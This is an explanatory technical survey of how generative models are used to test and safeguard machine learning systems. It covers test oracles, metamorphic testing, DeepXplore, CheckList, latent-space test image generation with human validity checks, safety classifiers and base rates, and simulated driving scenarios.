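# Generative models as tools for testing and safeguarding machine learning systems

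## What has to be tested, and how it was done before generative models

Machine learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. They include classifiers that sort pictures into categories, networks that steer a car from camera images, and chatbots. Testing such a system means searching for inputs on which it fails, preferably before its users find them. Safeguarding it means monitoring its inputs and outputs while it runs and blocking harmful ones. Engineers now use generative models for much of this work. These models have learned to produce new text, images or video resembling their training data. The system being tested, called the system under test, may itself be a generative model, such as a chatbot.

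### Why testing is hard

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a tester can read them. A deep neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, acquires its rules in training, and even its developers mostly do not know what they are. Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepXplore* that this measure is of little help with neural networks. In each of the fifteen networks they examined, ten randomly picked inputs executed all of the code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that the same input can produce different outputs, because of random sampling or retraining, and that testers often have to define correct behaviour statistically.

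There are also far too many possible inputs to try them all. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each. That allows 256^784, or roughly 10^1888, different images, nearly all of which look like static. The meaningful ones occupy a tiny region, and the network does not check whether an input lies inside it. An animal classifier given a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this lack of checking with a square-root function, which can raise an error when it receives a negative number.

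Even with a good input, a tester still needs to know the right output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades when Barr and colleagues wrote the survey, but none of the advances it lists addressed how to check the outputs. The survey calls an oracle sound if everything the oracle accepts is correct, and complete if the oracle accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to check each result, which is slow and expensive.

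Machine learning makes this worse because, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) observe in *Machine Learning Testing*, people build these systems to answer questions whose answers are not already known. If a procedure already gave the correct label for any photograph, nobody would need to train a classifier.

### Generative models and their three jobs

An image generator produces pictures from a latent space, a compressed space of number vectors. One early design, the variational autoencoder, jointly trains an encoder to compress each training image into a short vector and a decoder to rebuild the image from that vector. After training, the decoder can turn vectors that match no training image into new pictures. A generative adversarial network instead trains its generator against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. In both designs,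 a small step in the latent space can change a whole picture coherently, for instance by slanting a digit or thickening its stroke, whereas the same step in pixel space would only add noise. A language model predicts the next piece of text from what came before, and it writes by repeating that prediction.

Testers and safety engineers use generative models to write test inputs for other systems, to produce synthetic training data (examples made by a model rather than collected from the world), and to classify, for instance by deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Each of these jobs had its own methods before generative models, and each method needed a source of correct answers.

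### How testers found failures

In the standard method, developers collect examples, pay people to label them, and keep some out of training to use as a test. A digit classifier that agrees with the labels on 9,900 of 10,000 held-out digits has an accuracy of 99%. But the held-out examples share the quirks of the collection they came from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports new test sets for two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, apparently because the new pictures were slightly harder. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so held-out tests seem to be a decent way to choose between models but a poor guide to how often the chosen one will fail. They also miss rare combinations of features. Pei and colleagues give the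 example of a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. An ordinary test will reveal this fault only if the collection happens to include such a face.

Adversarial examples are inputs with a deliberate change so small that the right answer cannot have moved. The tester takes an image x with known label y and searches for a change δ that makes the classifier h as wrong as possible:

maximise L(h(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

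Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and the constraint keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Suppose the image shows a 7, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. A person still sees a 7 after the change, so if the classifier answers 2 it is wrong, and nobody has to inspect the image. The constraint also limits the search to images close to the originals, because a visible change would need a human check. Riccio and Tonella add that such pixel patterns seldom occur in the field unless the camera is broken, which makes them more relevant to security testing than to ordinary reliability.

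Metamorphic testing checks a relation between several of a program's outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) illustrates this with a program that finds the shortest path through a network of points. The program reports a distance of 34 from c to a, by way of d and b, which would be hard to confirm in a large network. But if the connections run both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. In the example, running the program on these other pairs exposes a bug. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. Few people know the sine of 28°, but any correct program must return the same value for 388°.

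In machine learning, the metamorphic relation is usually that a certain change to the input should not change the output. DeepTest, a tool described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, applied nine image transformations, including rain, fog, blur and rotation, to road photographs and found more than 1,000 erroneous behaviours in driving networks. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, an exact metamorphic relation gives an oracle that is complete, because every correct program passes, but not sound, because an incorrect program can pass too. For example, a sine function that returned zero for every angle would pass the 388° test. Someone also has to think of the relation and make sure that it holds. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) still treats metamorphic testing as a prominent remedy for the oracle problem, now in combination with language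 models.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, took a different source of answers: other networks. It also came with a measure of how thorough a set of tests is. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates,

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where T is the set of tests, N the set of neurons, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold. If a picture of a red car activates five neurons in a network of eight, coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. DeepXplore starts from an image that several networks all put in the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the image step by step so as to increase

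Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

The sum runs over the other networks, and F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first two terms therefore push network j away from the shared answer while keeping the other networks on it. The last term raises the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. Limits on how the image can change keep it plausible, for instance by allowing only uniform lightening or darkening. When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. One driving network correctly steered left on a road photograph but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues found thousands of such disagreements across their fifteen networks, at about one per second on a laptop.

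The method needs at least two networks for the same task, and it cannot detect a mistake that all of them share. The evidence for coverage as a measure of test quality is also weak. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 sets of tests with varying coverage and compared coverage with the number of defects found, counting successful adversarial attacks as defects. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. Adversarial attacks are an odd proxy for everyday errors, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites earlier studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs. DeepXplore's comparison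 between networks does not depend on coverage, so these results do not undermine it.

For text, the best-developed older method was the hand-written template. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language systems one ability at a time. To test whether a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, handles negation, the tester writes the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" and lists words to fill each blank. Three negations, four verbs and five nouns yield 60 sentences like "I didn't love the food", and the template determines the correct label for all of them. Google's commercial sentiment service of the time failed 76.4% of such cases. CheckList also includes two kinds of metamorphic test. One checks that the prediction stays the same after a change that should not affect it, such as a different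 place name in a tweet. The other checks that a change does not move the prediction in the wrong direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners, those working unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests each and found 2.2 bugs that they thought worth fixing. Those with CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. Templates are still limited by the tester's imagination, since a person has to think of both the sentence pattern and the fillers. Ribeiro and colleagues already used a language model to help with the fillers. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". This saved people from having to think of the verbs, but a person then had to sort them into positive and negative ones.

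### How developers stretched training data

Labelled training examples cost money too, and developers have long multiplied them by making simple edits, which is called data augmentation. They mirror a photograph of a cat, or crop its edges, and add the copy to the training set under the label "cat". In text they swap a word for a synonym. The copy keeps the original label without anyone checking it, which saves work but can introduce errors. A mirrored "b" looks like a "d". A mirrored road photograph needs the opposite steering angle, and a crop can cut out the pedestrian. Replacing "fine" with "good" works in "a fine meal" but makes nonsense of "a fine of fifty pounds". Ribeiro and colleagues had this problem with synonym swaps in their tests, and used a language model to keep only the synonyms that suited the context.

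Developers can also retrain a model on the failures that a testing tool finds. Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's images to the 60,000 MNIST training digits, labelled them by majority vote among the networks, and retrained. Average accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. But most of the networks can make the same mistake, and then retraining teaches the error. A more basic limit is that all these edits rework pictures and sentences that somebody has already collected, so flipping and cropping cannot add snow to a picture of a sunny road.

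### How filters kept out harmful content

The simplest safeguard is a keyword list. A chatbot's operator might block every message that contains "break into". This blocks "How do I break into my neighbour's house?", but it also blocks "Why do people in musicals break into song?" and lets through a burglar's question about "getting past a lock".

A discriminative classifier does better than a list because it is trained on many phrasings and can catch some that no list contains. People label some thousands of messages as harmful or harmless, and the model learns to use the whole text of a message to estimate the probability that it is harmful. Unlike a generative model, it learns only to separate the two classes and cannot write messages. When a new kind of harm appears or the operator changes what it forbids, people must label more messages, and they do not always agree on the labels.

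Both tools remain in use. Google's guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, advises teams to write a few dozen test queries per category by hand, expand them with data synthesis tools, and run a safety classifier over the system's answers. It lists blocklists as one possible remedy. Classifiers may have low accuracy on loosely defined categories such as hate speech, so the guide recommends that human raters check uncertain cases. It also warns that raters with different backgrounds may label the same text differently. It recommends including test queries that look innocent, since safety features will probably catch crude language.

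### Five terms and a worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about home repairs, and a safety classifier is meant to flag requests for help with burglary. A tester starts with the question "How do I break into my neighbour's house?", labelled "harmful", and has a generator write variations.

- "How do I get into the house next door without the owners noticing?" is a good test. It is a real request, and it is still harmful.
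- "How do I get into my own house if I've lost the key?" is also a real request, but a harmless one.
- "House the the key neighbour Tuesday into" is not a request at all.

An input is valid if a person would judge that it belongs to the domain the system is meant to handle. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from that domain. The gibberish is invalid. A valid input need not be realistic, so a crudely edited picture of a dog is still valid for an animal classifier. Label preservation means that the changed input still belongs to its intended class. The lost-key question is valid but has not kept its label, and a tester who overlooks this will record an error when the classifier correctly lets it through.

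The remaining terms describe the classifier. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, the base rate is 1%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, 90% in this example. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, 95% in this example.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
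| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, about 15%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity p and base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

s·b / (s·b + (1 − p)·(1 − b)).

On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, the same classifier flags 90 of the harmful messages and 5 of the harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. Only the base rate has changed from the previous example. The percentage of correct flags therefore means little unless readers also know the proportion of harmful messages in the test set.

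Poor label preservation also distorts the other figures. If 20 of the tester's 100 "harmful" variations have become harmless, the classifier will flag 72 of the 80 harmful ones and 1 of the 20 harmless ones. The tester counts 73 flags out of 100 and reports a sensitivity of 73%, when the true figure is 90%.

### What generators gain and what they cost

Most older methods that went beyond a labelled collection kept the right answer known by limiting what could change. An adversarial pixel change is too small to alter what a picture shows, and a template has its label written into it. A generator without these limits can produce thousands of realistic images far from anything in the original collection, or thousands of requests in words that no tester would have thought of. But changes that large can also change the right answer. When Riccio and Tonella showed people house numbers made by one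 generator, they accepted 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the intended digit. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejects automatic validity checks because they don't test whether the label is preserved, and relies on human assessors instead.

People cannot review everything a generator produces, so the obvious way to save effort is to have a language model judge the outputs too. Its judgments then need to be checked against answers that someone has to supply.

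## Generating test images for image classifiers

A tester can use an image generator to vary a picture that a classifier labels correctly until the classifier's answer changes. The new answer may be a mistake, or the original label may no longer fit the picture. So far only people can reliably tell which has happened. When researchers asked people to check, between 4% and 92% of the apparent failures were real, depending on the generator and the task.

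### From a latent vector to a picture

For each training image, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of vectors, with a mean and a variance for every number in the vector. The decoder then rebuilds the image from a vector drawn at random from that distribution. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distributions depart from a standard normal distribution. This keeps large gaps out of the latent space, so a vector between those of two training images usually decodes to a plausible picture.

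A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random vector directly into a picture. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so a tester can choose what the picture shows, such as the digit 7. GAN pictures often look more realistic than those of a variational autoencoder (VAE), but GANs are harder to train. Training can end in mode collapse, where the GAN produces only a few kinds of picture.

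To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to images in many small steps and train a network to undo it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, removes noise from a small latent image instead of from pixels. A text prompt guides the process, and a decoder turns the result into the full picture. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a latent image with 64 by 64 points and 4 values per point, or 16,384 numbers, which decodes into a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. It also notes that "latent space" is a loose term for diffusion models, because it could refer to several of their internal representations. The searches below change the latent vector from which the noise removal starts.

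### The search

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* runs the same genetic algorithm on all three kinds of generator. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst, and recombines the rest.

1. **Seed.** The search needs a latent vector z whose picture the classifier labels correctly. For a VAE, the encoder supplies it from a test image with a known label. For a GAN or a diffusion model, the tester draws a random vector and sets the class with a label or a prompt. If the classifier gets this first picture wrong, the seed is useless.
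2. **Mutation.** The algorithm makes 25 variations of the seed, z_mut = z + ε·δ. Here ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and δ is the step size.
3. **Fitness.** The generator renders each variation as a picture x, and the classifier returns a confidence σ for every class. The score is the confidence in the expected class minus the highest confidence in any other class:

   fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x), over all classes i other than the expected one.

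4. **Stopping.** A negative score means that some other class has overtaken the expected one. The search then returns that picture and ends.
5. **Selection and crossover.** Otherwise the 10 variations with the lowest scores survive. To replace the other 15, the algorithm cuts two survivors at the same random point, joins the front of one to the back of the other, and mutates the result. It also clamps every number to the range that occurred in the generator's training, because vectors outside that range tend to give unrealistic pictures.
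6. **Repetition.** The search runs for at most 250 rounds. When the best score does not change, δ doubles. When it changes, δ returns to its starting value.

Suppose the seed image shows a 9, and the classifier's confidence is 0.90 for a 9 and 0.06 for a 4. The fitness is the difference, 0.84. Some rounds later, a variation gets 0.46 for a 9 and 0.49 for a 4, so its fitness is −0.03 and the search stops. The tester needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not access to its internals. But the fitness also falls if the image really becomes a 4, and the algorithm can't distinguish this from a mistake by the classifier.

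### How many failures were real

The benchmark covered five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN), small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and two classes of ImageNet photographs, teddy bears and pizzas. Each generator produced 100 seeds per task, and each search ran with two starting steps, one ten times as large as the other. Two of the 364 human assessors then looked at each misclassified picture and either chose the class it showed or said that it showed nothing from the domain. A picture counted as valid only if both assigned it to some class in the domain.

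With the diffusion model on handwritten digits and small steps, the classifier labelled 87 of the 100 seeds correctly, and the search turned 44 of these into misclassifications. Assessors accepted 20 of the 44 as digits, but only 6 of those still showed the intended digit, so 14% of the apparent failures were real. For pizza with large steps, the search turned all 73 seeds into misclassifications. All 73 images were valid and 63 still showed a pizza, so 86% of the apparent failures were real.

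The table gives the real failures among the apparent ones for large steps.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The thirty combinations of generator, task and step size produced 1,819 apparent failures. Of these, 1,177 were valid, and 634 of the valid ones had also kept their label, about 35% of the total. Ranking generators by the number of misclassifications would sometimes be wrong. On house numbers, for example, the diffusion model found the most misclassifications, 95, but the fewest real failures.

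### Why the generator and the task matter so much

One reason is probably the classifier's accuracy, which was 99.46% on the handwritten digits and 75% on ImageNet. A very accurate classifier makes few mistakes near a typical seed, so the search has to move further, with δ doubling whenever it gets stuck. The further it moves, the more likely it is to leave the seed's class. With the VAE and small steps, 250 rounds produced a misclassification from only 4 of 99 digit seeds. On ImageNet, nearly every usable seed produced one.

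Classes also differ in how much a picture has to change before a person would label it differently. One extra stroke turns a 5 into a 6, whereas a pizza has to lose most of its recognizable features. With large steps, 86% of the diffusion model's valid pizza pictures kept their label, but only 56% of its valid teddy bear pictures did.

Each generator also makes some kinds of pictures better than others. The VAEs made such poor ImageNet pictures that the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bear seeds. Stable Diffusion had learned from colour photographs before the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on each dataset, and it was poorly suited to small greyscale digits. It may have had an unfair advantage in the ImageNet tasks, because the researchers fine-tuned it separately on teddy bears and on pizzas, whereas the GAN had to cover a thousand classes.

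Larger steps had no consistent effect on the quality of the tests. With the diffusion model, they cut the number of real failures from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95 on house numbers but raised it from 29 of 78 to 37 of 87 on CIFAR-10. They reliably saved time, which matters because diffusion models are slow. On the researchers' hardware, the diffusion model took about 961 milliseconds to make a digit and the GAN took 0.7. With large steps and images made one at a time, a search averaged about 11 minutes per digit seed with the diffusion model and 2 seconds with the GAN, and the GAN found more than three times as many real failures. For simple images, the GAN is therefore the better choice for both speed and failures found, even though it is the older type of generator.

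### What automated validators can and cannot check

Paying two people to check every image is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the task. Riccio and Tonella compared two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, with 220 human assessors. Both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE reconstructs images accurately only when they are similar to its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an invalid input.

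The tools set the limit differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of such images, 0.01% in this study, would exceed it. DAIV also needs images from another domain, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier, and picks the limit that best separates the two sets of images.

The pictures came from five test generators on three tasks. The validators accepted 84% of them and agreed with people 78% of the time. They wrongly rejected some pictures and wrongly accepted others. DeepXplore, the tool that changes pixels to make networks disagree, left grey patches on the black background of handwritten digits. People accepted 81% of these pictures, but each validator accepted only 35%, because no training digit had such a background. On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 20 pictures from Sinvad, a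 tool that searches a generator's latent space. The human assessors agreed with each other on only 10 of the 20, and rejected 4 of those as showing no real object. A VAE trained on a dataset as varied as ImageNet can rebuild almost any texture, including a meaningless patchwork of textures.

Lost labels are a more basic problem, because neither validator takes the intended label into account. If a search turns a 5 into a clean 1, the VAE rebuilds the 1 accurately and the validator accepts it. Adjusting the limit would not help, since the picture is a good digit. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) replaces the single reconstruction error with thirteen image metrics and uses active learning, in which the program selects examples for people to label. This may bring validators closer to human judgement of validity, but judging a picture valid does not establish that it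 still shows a 5.

Riccio and Tonella also asked their assessors that question. All seeds were 5s or pizzas, and the table gives the share of valid pictures that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 58% | 9% | 83% |
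| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of the generator | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | A vector drawing of the digit | 93% | 9% | not tested |

The pizza column is based on at most 20 pictures per tool. On handwritten digits, the two pixel-based tools kept far more labels than the two that used generative models. But half of the valid house numbers from DLFuzz, a pixel-based tool, no longer looked like a 5 to the assessors, perhaps because the originals are small and blurry and a small change can make people read them differently. DeepJanus, which uses no neural generator, did as badly as Sinvad on house numbers. The assumption that a small change keeps the label therefore needs checking for each kind of image, whatever the tool.

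### Pulling pictures back towards the average

Clamping only keeps the search from leaving the generator's familiar range. Truncation goes further and pulls every vector towards the middle. It is common in StyleGAN, a family of GANs that first converts the random vector into an intermediate vector w and then makes the picture from w. If w̄ is the average of these intermediate vectors, truncation replaces w with

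w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with 0 < ψ ≤ 1.

At ψ = 1, nothing changes. At ψ = 0.6, the vector moves 40% of the way to the average, so a value of 2.0 becomes 1.4 if the average is 0.5. Vectors near the average produce pictures that look more typical and more alike.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how this affects tests. They blended each picture's vector with one from a rival class and used binary search to find the smallest amount of blending that changed the classifier's prediction. For each setting, they collected 25 such pictures and asked two annotators whether each was a valid example of its original class. This question covers both validity and label preservation.

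On handwritten digits, the annotators accepted 11 of 25 pictures without truncation and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, but diversity, measured as the average visual distance between accepted pictures, fell from 0.194 to 0.152. The 11 accepted pictures took 504 seeds and the 20 took 455, so the yield doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 accepted pictures per 100 seeds. Stronger truncation, at ψ = 0.5, lowered the number accepted to 17 and the diversity to 0.143. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at ψ = 0.6. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was already 23 without truncation.

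With 25 pictures per setting, only the large jump on handwritten digits is convincing. The rise from 13 to 17 and the drop from 20 to 17 could easily be chance, so the study does not establish 0.6 as the best value. An adaptive variant that lowered ψ only for seeds that failed an initial quality check looked more efficient. On handwritten digits it gave 15 good tests from 161 seeds, with a diversity of 0.252, higher than without truncation. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

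### Newer ways to steer the search

Genetic search wastes many pictures because its mutations are random. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a tool that instead calculates how to change the picture. It attaches an auxiliary network to a diffusion model, leaves the diffusion model unchanged, and trains the auxiliary network afresh for each test. The training minimises the sum of two terms: the pixel distance between the new picture and the original generated one, and the classifier's distance from a chosen wrong answer. To adjust the auxiliary network, HyNeA traces the error back through the classifier and all the steps of noise removal, so the tester needs access to the classifier's internals, which the genetic algorithm does not require.

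Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with the benchmark's genetic search and with Mimicry, a tool that blends StyleGAN vectors. HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures in a similar running time, and people rated its images up to 90% more realistic. The pixel term discourages large changes but doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its original label, so the researchers also had people judge whether the label still applied and recorded how often the judges were unsure.

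*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduced LATTE, which generates tests without repeated search. It moves a seed image's latent vector up to halfway towards that of an image from another class, then decodes the result once to produce the test. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, LATTE found nearly 3,000 failures from 100 seeds for a classifier with 99.04% accuracy, more than Sinvad or Mimicry found with the same budget.

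Duan and colleagues count any change in the classifier's answer as a failure, but not as a definite error. They use a separate vision model to measure how far each picture has drifted from its seed, and LATTE's pictures drift less than those of rival tools. But a 5 and a 6 can be close by such a measure, and none of the study's six metrics involves a person's judgement of the label. Because other latent-space tools produced many digit images that no longer matched their original labels, the 3,000 is better read as a count of candidates for inspection.

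### Tests that start from a description

Testers can also use text prompts to keep control of the label, by stating what must stay the same. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from an existing photograph. One model writes a caption, such as "a yellow bird on a twig". A language model then picks out the words that can change without affecting the label, suggests alternatives, and writes a new caption with, say, a blue bird. Finally, a diffusion model makes a picture from the new caption, guided by the outlines in the original photograph so that the layout stays the same.

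Human assessors found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen DILLEMA pictures had kept their label. The classifier ResNet18 misclassified 53% of the pictures, but when assessors looked at 100 of the misclassified ones, they considered only 82.7% valid. These results are inconsistent. If 17.3% of the misclassified pictures are invalid, and misclassified pictures make up 53% of the total, then about 9% of all pictures should be invalid, not 0.3%. Baresi and colleagues used different types of question for the two samples, which may explain the gap. The lower validity figure is the relevant one for a tester, because it describes the pictures that would go into a bug report. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the valid pictures may also have been misclassified only because they were synthetic.

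*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) starts with a written requirement, such as "if the digit is a 7 and is very thick, then label as 7", instead of a photograph. The method selects the training images that meet the "if" part and fine-tunes a diffusion model on them, with the "if" part as the caption. The same words are then used as the prompt to generate new test images. The "then" part is the test oracle, which a short program can check.

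When tests are generated from requirements, a failure already belongs to a described category, whereas a tester who finds a misclassified picture through latent search still has to work out what is wrong with it. The digit classifier that Mozumder and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 99.49% and passed about 97% of the tests for five of the six digit requirements, but it did noticeably worse on very thick 7s. The oracle can also be deliberately loose. One ImageNet requirement accepts any of 59 bird labels for an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. A classifier that labels a goldfinch as a pelican passes, so a failure means a cruder mistake than in an ordinary test.

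All this depends on the pictures matching their prompts. Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving scenes, 91.9% of the pictures met the "if" part, according to classifiers that the researchers trained for this check. They also inspected samples of failed tests themselves and reported false-positive rates below 11.5%. This sounds reassuring until one looks at the denominator. If p is the share of tests that the system passes and m the share of failed tests whose picture meets the "if" part, their rate is

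(1 − m)(1 − p),

which is the share of all tests, passed ones included, that are false alarms. One driving requirement says that the car must accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 failed tests for it, and in every one there was a vehicle within 10 metres, so the driving network had been right not to accelerate. The reported false-positive rate was 11.3%, but as far as the sample shows, every failure was false.

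The generator had apparently not learned the distances precisely. Its training images for this requirement included scenes with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. When Mozumder and colleagues removed those scenes and fine-tuned the generator again, only 1 of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image also did not match its prompt.

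## Generating driving scenarios and simulated worlds

The driving tests described so far each used a single picture. A car that reacts correctly to every picture can still crash, because its steering and braking change what it encounters next. Testers therefore also need scenarios, or stretches of traffic where other road users move and respond. They run most scenarios in simulation, and since about 2023 they have increasingly used generative models to create them.

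### Why road miles are not enough

In the United States, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve a tree, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. This works out to one tree collision per 836 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered nearly 200 million miles by February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). At the average US rates, that distance would produce about 370 crashes but only an expected 0.25 collisions with a tree. Even a large fleet therefore gathers almost no evidence about many specific dangers, and staging them in real traffic would be irresponsible.

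### How a scenario differs from a picture

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, a framework for testing robots, describe the interaction between a system and its surroundings as a loop:

o_t = ψ(s_t), a_t = π(o_t), s_{t+1} = δ(s_t, a_t).

The state s_t is the position and speed of everything in the world at time t. The system under test receives an observation o_t, such as a camera frame, and responds with an action a_t, such as braking. The simulator then computes the next state. A test for an image classifier stops after one observation, but in a driving test every later observation depends on earlier actions, so replaying a recorded video is not enough. If the tested car brakes where the recorded car did not, the rest of the video shows the view from the wrong place. The same loop of observation and action describes a language-model agent in a simulated environment.

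Simulation partly solves the oracle problem. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can detect a collision without a human label. But the tested car may not be at fault. If a lorry hits it from behind at a red light, no driving software could have prevented the crash. Testers therefore need to check whether a competent driver could have avoided the collision, which is the counterpart of checking label preservation. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found two that report a "solution rate", the share of generated scenarios for which a plausible safe manoeuvre exists.

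### From crash reports to simulator scripts

Police and safety agencies describe thousands of real crashes in written reports, and a language model can turn these reports into scripts that a simulator runs. One tool, SoVAR, uses a language model to extract the weather, the road layout and each vehicle's actions from a report by the US road safety agency. It then computes points along each vehicle's path and replays the crash with the system under test driving one of the cars.

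A replay tests only one version of the crash. LeGEND, another tool that Song and colleagues describe, has one language model summarise the crash report as a sequence of actions. A second model turns the summary into a logical scenario, which has ranges instead of fixed numbers, such as a car cutting in 5 to 30 metres ahead at 40 to 80 km/h. A genetic algorithm then searches these ranges for dangerous combinations of values. Language models are poor at choosing such ranges, so LeGEND uses default values when the model's confidence is low.

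The scripts often contain errors. Language models have added traffic lights that nobody asked for, built roads with the wrong number of lanes, and called simulator functions that do not exist. One failed to recognise "a car in front does not move" as a description of a blocked road. ChatScene reduces the coding errors by having the model describe the scenario in words only. The tool then finds matching pieces of working code in a prepared library and assembles them. This makes the script more likely to run, but it limits the tool to scenarios that can be built from the library.

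### Steering other drivers towards a crash

Diffusion models can generate paths as well as pictures. The input is a map and the recent movements of the vehicles on it, and the output is a path for each vehicle over the next few seconds. A model trained on ordinary traffic mostly produces ordinary traffic. To get dangerous traffic without retraining it, the tester adds guidance, which nudges the half-finished path τ after each step of noise removal:

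τ ← τ − α∇J(τ).

J is a loss that is low for the kind of path the tester wants, ∇J is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the size of the nudge. SAFE-SIM, a tool published in 2024, combines several objectives in its loss. In symbols, their weighted sum is

J = w₁J_collision + w₂J_speed + w₃J_time + w₄J_others + w₅J_route.

The first term draws the attacking vehicle towards the tested car. The next two control the relative speed of these two vehicles and the time left before impact. J_others keeps the remaining vehicles from hitting each other, and J_route keeps the attacker on the road.

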